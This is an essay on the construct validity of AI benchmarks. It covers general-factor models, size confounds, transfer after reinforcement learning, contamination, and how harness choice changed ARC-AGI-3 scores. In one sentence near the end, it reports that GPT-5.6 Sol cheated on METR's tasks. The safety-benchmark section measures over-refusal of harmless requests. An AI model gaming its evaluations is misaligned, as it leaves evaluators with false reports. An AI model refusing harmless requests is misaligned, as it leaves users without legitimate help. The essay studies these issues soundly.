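In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can fit a single-factor model even when no general ability produced them. Suppose there are 1,000 small skills, such as carrying a digit or knowing a date, and a model's level in one is unrelated to its level in the others. Each benchmark draws on 500 of them at random, and the score is the total. Any two benchmarks then have about 250 skills in common, so their scores correlate at about 250/500 = 0.5. Ten such benchmarks would have 45 correlations, all close to 0.5, and a single factor with loadings of 0.71 would closely reproduce them all. Researchers would normally take this as good evidence for a general ability.

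The pattern holds even if some benchmarks draw on more skills than others. Two benchmarks that draw on 800 and 200 skills share about 160, and their correlation is 160/√(800 × 200) = 0.4. This is the product of √0.8 and √0.2, as it would be if these were the benchmarks' loadings on one factor.

The psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006. In their theory, a child's abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow, as reading helps someone learn mathematics. With two abilities, the final levels are:

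x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

K₁ and K₂ are the levels the two abilities would each reach alone, and m is how strongly each ability raises the other. If K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the final levels is 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.55 if m is 0.3 and 0.8 if m is 0.5. Something similar could happen in AI if learning to program made a model better at learning mathematics and vice versa.

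Developers could test these explanations by training many small models of the same size, varying the amount of code in the training text and keeping everything else fixed. If extra code improved scores in everything, including history, a general ability would be a natural explanation. If it improved mathematics but not history, shared skills or mutual help would be more likely. To distinguish shared skills from mutual help, they could test each model repeatedly during training. Mutual help takes time to build up, so the correlation between abilities should start low and grow, whereas benchmarks that share skills should correlate from the start.

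### When size affects every score

Model size is an obvious common cause of AI models' scores, and people's scores have no equivalent. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns argues that general factors largely measure model size.

Kearns used scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of models that anyone can download. The sample has 4,395 models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve to predict each subtask's scores from model size, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Size explained from 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on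 the subtask.

Kearns then compared three ways of estimating capabilities:

- **A latent factor model** explains the scores by five factors plus error, with no information about size.
- **Observational scaling laws**, the method of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, use principal components and so have no separate error for each subtask.
- **The structured capabilities model**, which is Kearns's own, has five factors and separate errors, and lets each factor depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters.

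In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the subtasks' shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that including size showed the dominant factor to be an illusion, and that the general factor Ilić and Gignac had found in an earlier version of the leaderboard was also best explained as a proxy for size.

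The thesis contains evidence against this conclusion. Unlike the ordinary model, the structured model includes size and uses scores that Kearns converted with an inverted logistic curve. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size. So the change of scale split up the dominant factor, and including size made hardly any difference. These percentages also depend on where the software placed the axes.

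Including model size improved two standard measures that reward a good fit and penalise extra complexity, but other measures got slightly worse. For example, the comparative fit index, for which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.984 to 0.978. The two improvements show that knowing a model's size helps to describe its scores, which few people would doubt.

The thesis also tests prediction. Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and fitted a line using the models in the bottom 80% on the missing subtask. The line then had to predict the scores of the top 20%. Averaged over the 19 subtasks, the squared errors (on the converted scale) were:

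| Predictor | Bottom 80% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling laws | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

The structured model's lead over observational scaling laws is not statistically significant. It had lower error on the top models in 12 of 19 subtasks, and chance alone would produce at least 12 such wins about 18% of the time. About 70% of its lead comes from one subtask, on which both methods did badly.

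The comparison with size is more informative. Both sets of capabilities predicted the missing scores much better than size did, which they could not have done if they were only proxies for size. The largest component of the scores also shrank by only about a fifth when Kearns removed the effect of size. Something besides the number of parameters makes a model good at many subtasks at once, though it could simply be the amount of training text, which Kearns did not control for.

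General ability could be real even if it correlated perfectly with model size. Someone who recorded only a heater's settings could predict the pressure of a gas in a closed container quite well, but the gas's temperature is still real and explains why heating raises the pressure. Similarly, size could raise scores by raising a general ability, though it could instead improve many skills separately.

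Comparing models of the same size would remove the correlation between scores that comes from differences in size. Training those models on equal amounts of text, but with different mixtures of subjects, would be better still. Any general factor that remained would have to come from something other than scale.

### Models with the same ancestors

A table with thousands of models may contain far less evidence than its size suggests. *AI Cartography* points out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are versions of a small number of base models, which people have trained further, merged or compressed. Suppose one company trains a base model on unusually large amounts of code and mathematics, and other people make 100 versions of it. All 100 will tend to be good at both subjects, but together they provide only one piece of evidence that coding and mathematical ability go together.

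*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as a common cause to control for. It analyses over 1,500 models on the leaderboard's six benchmarks and explains their scores by three latent capabilities that affect each other, in this order: general problem-solving, instruction following and mathematical reasoning.

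This is a stronger claim than a factor analysis makes, since it implies that improving a model's ability to follow instructions should improve its mathematics. Jin and colleagues inferred it from existing models because retraining enough models to test it would be very expensive. The direction of the arrows therefore depends on their assumptions, including that the relationships are linear and that the base model is the confounder that matters. The last arrow might also result from how answers are scored. If a benchmark gives credit only for answers in a required format, a model that follows instructions better will get a higher mathematics score without being better at mathematics.

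Researchers could check that arrow with a small experiment. They could train one copy of each of ten base models to follow instructions, using examples without mathematics, and compare each copy's mathematical answers with the original's. Marking the answers by hand or with a lenient program would keep their format from affecting the scores.

Cai and colleagues handle ancestry by grouping models into families. Their formula for a model's abilities is:

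**ability = family effect + effect of size + effect of training text**

There is also a small term for the combination of size and text. Each family has its own value for each of the four abilities, while the effects of size and text are the same for all families. The data cover 285 models in 170 families. A base model and its further-trained version count as separate families, so the two can be compared. For example, the chat version of Yi-1.5 was clearly better than the base model at following instructions and about the same at everything else, except perhaps slightly better at mathematics.

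To test the formula, Cai and colleagues predicted the scores of large models from data that included only smaller members of their families. They gave each prediction a range that should contain the true score 95% of the time, and nearly all the ranges did. Most were fairly narrow, except on two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, where scores don't rise steadily with size. The formula therefore does well on the second of the four tests, at least for new models on old benchmarks. But this isn't evidence that the four abilities are mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logic, because any other choice of axes would have given the same predictions.

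Some of the formula's results are also odd. For a budget of about 4 × 10²¹ operations, the best model for mathematical ability is a tiny one, with 70 million parameters, trained on 9.5 trillion tokens. The best model for common sense has 4.5 billion parameters and is trained on only 150 billion tokens. Both results are at the edge of the range that Cai and colleagues allowed. This is probably because developers often train all the sizes in a family on the same amount of text. The estimated benefit of more text then comes mostly from comparing different families, and newer families may have better data as well as more of it. Developers could separate these effects by training one family in which size and amount of text vary independently.

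### Noisy scores and an unrepresentative sample

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, who carried out the *AI Cartography* study, analysed answers to individual questions by over 4,000 models on the same six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, three of which are enough to show the problem:

| Structure | Predicting hidden answers | Error in fitting correlations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.95 | 0.09 |
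| One general ability | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| A general ability plus one specific to each benchmark | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The middle column gives the AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The structure with no general ability does as well as the one with both general and specific abilities. This makes sense because a model's other answers on the same benchmark predict a hidden one very well. The correlations between benchmarks support including a general ability, which is why Hardy and colleagues prefer the last structure.

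They also moved questions between benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again, and the more flexible structures still fitted well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark's questions belong together, and even weaker evidence that the benchmark's name describes an ability.

None of the six structures fully explained the answers. If a structure is correct, then among models with the same abilities, getting one question right shouldn't predict getting another right. But under every structure, some pairs of questions stayed correlated. The two questions might, for instance, have similar wording or require the same format. A statistician who ignores these correlations could mistake the effect of similar wording for an ability.

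The study also divides the variation in benchmark scores by source. Differences between benchmarks, mainly in difficulty, accounted for 43% of it, and differences between the people or organisations that submitted the models accounted for about 9%. Architecture accounted for 4% and the type of further training for 2%. Most of the rest came from combinations of these factors and unexplained variation. The submitter's identity is useful mainly as a proxy for things the leaderboard doesn't record, such as the training data. If submitters had to declare these, researchers could study them directly.

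General ability had a more regular relationship with size than the raw scores did. The effect of size on raw scores varied so much between benchmarks, architectures and submitters that Hardy and colleagues call the average misleading. They rate its reliability at 0.53, where 1 means that the effect is the same everywhere. For general ability the figure was 0.97, though they calculated it somewhat differently. We would want this regularity from a construct, but we should also expect it if the factor mostly reflects size, as Kearns suspects.

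The choice of construct also affects which models rank highest. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general ability, their ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% of theirs. People mostly use leaderboards to choose among the best models, whose ranks depend most on the method of analysis.

Cleaner scores would not make the sample of models representative. The leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because, according to its creators, its six benchmarks don't assess newer models' ability to reason and carry out tasks. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests. Such selection can distort correlations. If a company releases a model only when its average score is high, any released model that is weak in mathematics has to be strong in something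 else, so mathematics will seem less related to other subjects than it is.

Researchers could reduce the noise by running each model several times and publishing every answer. To make the benchmarks more representative, they could list the kinds of task they care about and sample from the list, instead of using whichever benchmarks are popular. Including failed and unreleased models would also help, but only the companies have those.

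### How many dimensions there are

These studies disagree about how many abilities explain the scores, although their data come largely from the same leaderboard. Jin and colleagues found three abilities behind six benchmarks, and Cai and colleagues chose four for twelve. Kearns needed five for the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard alone. But Cai and colleagues had used that benchmark as an anchor because they assumed it depends on a single ability.

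An average over 19 subtasks hides the differences between them, so the numbers don't really conflict. The choice of tasks and models also matters, as the ADeLe Team argued about earlier studies.

Safety benchmarks measure dimensions that capability benchmarks miss. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks to 192 language models. They found three groups of benchmarks, which they interpret as measuring strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and recognising harm in context. Together the three abilities explained 77% of the variation between models.

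HarmBench and SORRY-Bench score models higher for refusing harmful requests, and they ranked the models very similarly. OR-Bench-Hard scores models higher for answering harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and its scores were negatively correlated with those of the other two. Averaging all three into a "safety score" would reward strictness on two of the benchmarks and penalize it on the third.

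We could describe each model using either of two pairs of axes. The first pair is its scores on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. The second is its strictness and its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. The negative correlation between the scores suggests that models differ more in strictness than in this ability. A developer would probably find the second pair more useful, because making a model stricter raises one score and lowers the other, while making it better at telling the requests apart would raise both.

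Rivera and colleagues ran every model on every question themselves, so they had no missing scores to fill in. They could also check how many questions were redundant. Three tests of 25 questions each, less than 2% of the total, estimated the three abilities to within about 5% of a standard deviation. With tests this short, it would be easy to run hundreds of models on several independently written sets of questions and see whether the same three dimensions appear each time.

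Gaps in the scores make it much harder to tell how many dimensions there are. A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index replaces its single number with four axes and includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. One axis was clearly not enough, because people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and most do no better than guessing on the science questions in GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

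But the table had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations, or about six scores per test-taker. The developers of the four-axis index ran their program several times from different starting points, and it settled on different sets of axes. They then assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, but the runs still disagreed. All ten runs settled on the same axes only after the developers also assumed that each new model in a series is probably better than the last. The axes were fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (the ability to carry out long tasks), and older question-answering benchmarks.

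The last of these may not be an ability. The benchmarks that define it are old and nearly saturated, and nobody has tested the newest models on them. Their scores could correlate just because people ran the same generation of models on them. Running today's models on these benchmarks would be cheap and would probably show whether this is the reason.

Even with the same axes, six runs put the best models above the average person in fluid intelligence, and the other four put them below. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The extra assumptions are plausible, and the four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version, but whether it placed AI above the average person at abstract puzzles depended on where the program started.

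### The same test for people and machines

The four-axis index uses one set of curves for people and AI models. This assumes measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the construct in the same way in every group. The curve f_b in the thesis must therefore be the same for both groups, so that a person and a model with equal ability have the same expected score.

Suppose a law exam rewards both legal reasoning and the recall of many cases, and AI models recall cases far better than people do:

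- For people, score = 40 + 10 × reasoning.
- For AI models, score = 60 + 10 × reasoning.

A person with a reasoning ability of 2 will score 60, and a model with the same ability will score 80. If we read the model's score on the human line, we will conclude that its reasoning ability is 4.

With only one exam, nobody could tell the 20-point bonus from better reasoning. With several, we could detect the bonus if some exams required less recall, because the model's advantage would shrink on those. But if the bonus were the same on every exam, the scores would be equally consistent with exams that favour AI models and with AI models that reason better. To tell which was true, we would need at least one exam that we had independent reason to consider fair.

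Psychologists usually check invariance in stages. They first check whether the same questions group together in both populations. If so, they check whether each question has the same loading in both, and then whether people from the two populations with equal ability get equal scores. They can compare averages between populations only after the last stage. AI researchers could do the same, but they would need many people and many models to answer the same questions. The four-axis index can't supply this data because it treats each group of people as a single test-taker.

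Mixing people and AI models can also create a factor that exists in neither group, just as mixing old and new models can make unrelated scores correlate. Most people do well on the puzzles and badly on the science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, so the axis labelled "fluid intelligence" could partly reflect this difference between the groups. A good check would be to repeat the analysis on the AI models alone and see whether the same axis appears.

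Kearns thinks researchers should not expect theories of human abilities to apply unchanged to language models. Unlike people, language models can see thousands of the questions in advance, and scaling laws can predict their scores. Kearns recommends building an account of their abilities from what researchers already know about language models. This approach would suit someone who only wants to predict the scores of AI models.

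Tests designed only for AI would be less useful to anyone who needs to compare models with people, such as an employer who wants to know whether a model can replace a person. To allow that comparison, researchers could include a small set of the same questions in both AI and human tests. They would have to choose questions that people and models get wrong for the same reasons, which they could check by reading the wrong answers as well as counting the right ones.

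## Whether a construct survives new training and new test conditions

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score by making the model better at everything, or by training it on questions that look like the test, which may not improve the ability the test is meant to measure. A construct estimated from past models will predict the next model's scores only if the scores still depend on it in the same way after such changes in training.

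### Deep and contingent explanations

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, asked why a single variable accounts for so many of the differences between models. He ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captured about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant compared with components from random data. It gave positive weights to tasks that involve operating a computer over many steps, and negative weights to video understanding and advanced mathematics.

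The five models with the highest values on the second component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The method did not require this component to separate the models by developer.

Burnham describes two worlds that could produce such scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers do this work because customers want models that can do many things. The common cause of the scores would then be how much each developer can spend, rather than anything inside the models.

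Existing scores hardly show whether models have one general ability or many separately trained skills. A developer with twice its rivals' budget can buy more training data for mathematics, coding and law, and its model will probably score higher in all three. The scores will then correlate as if one ability had produced them. AI history has examples of both narrow skill and general ability. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go and could do nothing else, while early language models that had learned only to predict web text beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

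The two worlds would differ if a developer trained a model on one subject only. According to Epoch AI's earlier figures, a model with an index of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Suppose its developer trains it on coloured-grid puzzles until it scores 88% on ARC-AGI. That score corresponds to an index of about 155, so in the deep world the model's WeirdML score should rise to 68%, while in the contingent world it should stay at 59%.

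Burnham sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He would like to test models on an unusual benchmark absent from their training data to see whether the scores follow the first component. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Researchers who train models themselves at least know what they added.

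### Training on one subject

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested over 20 models that developers had trained to reason, and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, and another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers.

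The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved at programming, from 30% to 41% on LiveCodeBench, while the imitating copy fell to 22%. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on other tasks by the average percentage gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, this ratio was about 80% on other reasoning tasks. Nearly nine-tenths of the gain on those tasks came from ACPBench, a planning benchmark on which the score rose from 11% to 65%. Without ACPBench, the ratio would be about 15%.

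Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same base model and the same mathematics problems, and got 54% on ACPBench before any training. The jump from 11% therefore probably had a lot to do with how the first team posed or marked the questions. Cheng and colleagues also trained a second model, Gemma-3-12B. Some of their scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, reinforcement | Gemma before | Gemma, reinforcement |
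|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

The two trained copies of Qwen have almost the same score on MATH500, but one scores nearly twice as high as the other at programming, so a single ability cannot determine both scores. The copy that is better at harder mathematics got worse at programming.

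The two models trained by reinforcement learning moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemma gained at most 4.4 points on any mathematics benchmark. If the training hardly changed Gemma's general ability, we wouldn't expect its other scores to rise.

A fall in score can also be misleading, because it may not reflect a loss of knowledge. After imitation training, both models' scores on a set of science questions fell from 42% and 37% to exactly 0%, probably because the models had stopped giving answers in a form that the marking program could read.

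Other experiments with reinforcement learning found transfer between some subjects but not others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised average puzzle scores from 9% to 24% with one dataset and 21% with another, but made the models worse at coding. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports negligible transfer from mathematics to code or science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found some transfer between mathematics and code, but little from either to less structured subjects.

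*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science scores rose after training on other subjects, while logic, simulation and table-reading scores improved mainly after training on those tasks themselves. The first three subjects are common in pretraining text, so the paper suggests that the models may already have had the knowledge and needed only to learn to use it.

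These results don't fully fit either of Burnham's worlds. Training on mathematics can make a model worse at programming, which wouldn't happen if a developer could only raise one ability. It can also improve programming, so not all abilities need separate work. Transfer seems to depend on the starting model and the training method as well as the subjects, so a list of abilities estimated from finished models won't be enough to predict the effects of further training.

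### One attempt or a thousand

Reinforcement learning may give a model a new ability, or only make it use an old one more often. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving each model 1,024 attempts at every question. Before the reinforcement learning, the Qwen model solved an average of 73% of MATH500 problems per attempt, but it solved 98% at least once in 1,024 attempts.

In mathematics, training usually raised the score on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems that a model could solve within 1,024 attempts. To see how both can happen, suppose a benchmark has two questions, and a model's chances of solving them on each attempt are 50% and 1%. Training changes those chances to 90% and 0%. The average score on one attempt rises from about 26% to 45%. But given 1,024 attempts, the model would almost certainly have solved both questions before training, and afterward it would solve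 only the first.

Training doesn't always narrow what a model can do. On BoxNet, a task that the untrained model rarely solved, the single-attempt score rose from 4% to 10% after training, and the share of problems solved in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues also classified the strategies in the models' written reasoning on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of different strategies fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the untrained model had not used on that question, but the untrained model might have used it in a larger sample.

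Whether the model's mathematical ability rose therefore depends partly on what "ability" means. A customer who asks a question once cares whether the model gets it right on a single attempt. Someone searching for a proof, with a program that can check each attempt, may prefer the model that solves more problems when given a thousand attempts at each.

### Training on the test task

Developers can prepare a model for a test without using the test questions themselves, by training it on similar questions in the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured the effect of this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider it legitimate and probably unavoidable.

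They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such preparation. To adjust for training computation C, they fitted this formula:

score = chance + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

Here c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, α is how fast they rise after that, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

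Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. They also tried giving the practice material only to some older models, which produced a gap much like the original one. That gap also disappeared when they trained both groups further.

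The MMLU score seems to have risen without the construct, because newer models were better at multiple choice but did not know more. MMLU normally lists four answers and asks for a letter. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer, newer models had no significant advantage. On two other benchmarks, which normally use the full-text method, newer models gained an advantage only when the researchers switched to lettered options.

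The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Someone who practises hundreds of thousands of arithmetic word problems may really get better at arithmetic. The extra training could have taught older models what newer ones had already learned, so equal scores afterwards don't prove that the earlier gap was superficial.

Part of the threshold in pretraining loss that Du and colleagues found on MMLU may also be an effect of format, marking the point at which a model learns to handle lettered options. After practice on 64,000 examples, models began to rise above chance with about 6 × 10²⁰ operations of training computation instead of 10²².

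A model may be able to retrieve a fact in one format but not in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able to retrieve facts during training. If the model could already retrieve a fact in some other format, it could pick it out in a multiple-choice question by the expected time in 72% of cases, but could complete a sentence with it in only 32%.

### Equal preparation

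In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models equal preparation for 24 benchmarks by training each model on each benchmark's training questions before testing it. Without this training, two benchmarks ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. With it, the figure rose to 88%, and the first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%.

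This is evidence for something closer to Burnham's deep world, but the construct is now what Zhang and colleagues call "potential", meaning how well a model can do after a fixed amount of preparation. Much of it may reflect scale, since the component rises with training computation and the models in the sample range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. A developer choosing a base model would want to know its potential, but a customer who will use a finished model as it is would learn more from its scores without preparation.

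### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test material gets into the training data and raises a model's score above what it would get on new questions. Suppose a model can answer half the questions on a test unseen, but a random tenth of the test has leaked and the model has memorised those answers. It will score 55%, and the extra 5 points won't carry over to any other test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Li and Flanigan that Alpaca and Vicuna, two public collections of example answers for training chat models, both contain small amounts of benchmark-specific data. Anyone who trained a model on these collections would have exposed it to some of this data, perhaps unknowingly. Because the amounts were small, the finding is better evidence that contamination can happen this way than that it has a large effect.

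Developers often search training data for strings copied from a benchmark, but this can miss paraphrased questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to find exact copies, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Outsiders can't run this kind of check on private training data.

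Contamination is also hard to separate from ordinary preparation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps the top 10% of the text. Training on this selection could better prepare a model for a benchmark even if the selection contains none of the benchmark's questions.

### What the ability belongs to

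Developers can also raise a score without training the model at all. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, and its score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. A program called a harness shows the model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two harnesses:

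| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. A second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra did much better with the second harness and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

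OpenAI had already argued for such a change. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condensed the model's history. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features, so it considers the standard harness an unfair handicap. OpenAI also benefits from high scores. ARC Prize replies that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, and that using the same interface for all models makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize now reports both results.

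The choice of harness makes a large difference to claims about progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

One could say the ability belongs to the weights, which are the same in both harnesses. This view is natural if capabilities are dispositions, as Voudouris and colleagues hold. A glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it doesn't break when someone drops it, and a harness that discards a model's reasoning could hide an ability in the same way. But it is hard to say which harness reveals the ability. We can't simply choose the one with the highest score, because a harness that contained the solutions would give every model a perfect score.

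Alternatively, the ability could belong to the whole system of weights and software. This suits customers, who use the whole system. But then Astra is a different system in each harness, and a developer who updates the software creates a new system that needs new measurements.

Physicists often attribute a property to a substance under stated conditions. Water boils at 100°C at normal atmospheric pressure and at about 90°C on a mountain 3,000 metres high. It is the same substance in both places, and its boiling point depends on the pressure. A chemist states the pressure along with the boiling point, and can use a known curve to work out the boiling point at another pressure.

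For AI, the equivalent is to report an ability together with the harness, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts. The marking rules matter too, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks. This seems the best of the three options, but it is less useful than in chemistry because nobody has a curve for converting scores from one harness to another. Adding a fixed number of points won't work even for Astra, because going from no reasoning to maximum effort raised its score by 27.5 points in the standard harness and by 1.9 in the other, where it was already near the top of the scale.

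Mass is more convenient than a boiling point because it stays the same when the pressure changes. Researchers could look for a similarly stable quantity in AI by testing many models in several harnesses. If the models kept the same order and each harness shifted them along a common scale, one number per model would be enough. If some models gained far more than others from a particular harness, Q_m would need another entry for how well a model uses that harness.

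### Watching for a breakdown

A relation between a construct and a score can hold for years and then fail when developers change their methods. Zhang and colleagues ranked base models by how well they predicted recent text, then prepared the models equally and ranked them by benchmark score. The two rankings agreed for about 89% of pairs. For models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, they agreed for about 76%, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who had tested only base models would have trusted the relation too much.

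Researchers can notice such a failure early by publishing a predicted range for each new model's score before testing it, without refitting the curve afterwards. If the ranges should contain 95% of scores and misses are independent, at least two misses in ten would happen by chance about 9% of the time, and at least four about once in a thousand. If the four models that missed also shared a new training method, that method would be the first explanation to check.

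A single unusual model can distort an average error. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) predicts missing benchmark scores. In one of its tests, one model scored 15 standard deviations above the mean of the comparison models. One method's typical error on that group of models rose to 1.41 standard deviations, while another method's was 0.72. Researchers should therefore look at individual errors before deciding a relation has failed.

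The pattern of errors can also suggest a cause:

| Where a new model beats its prediction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| On old public questions but not on new ones of the same kind | Leaked questions |
| On lettered options but not when it writes its own answers | Practice with the format |
| On one subject, in every format | A real improvement in that subject |
| Only in a new harness | Different test conditions |

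To use such a table, researchers need private questions, several formats and a fixed harness. They can also rerun a few old models whenever they change the software or the marking. The weights of those models have not changed, so if their scores move by more than the usual noise, the test has changed.
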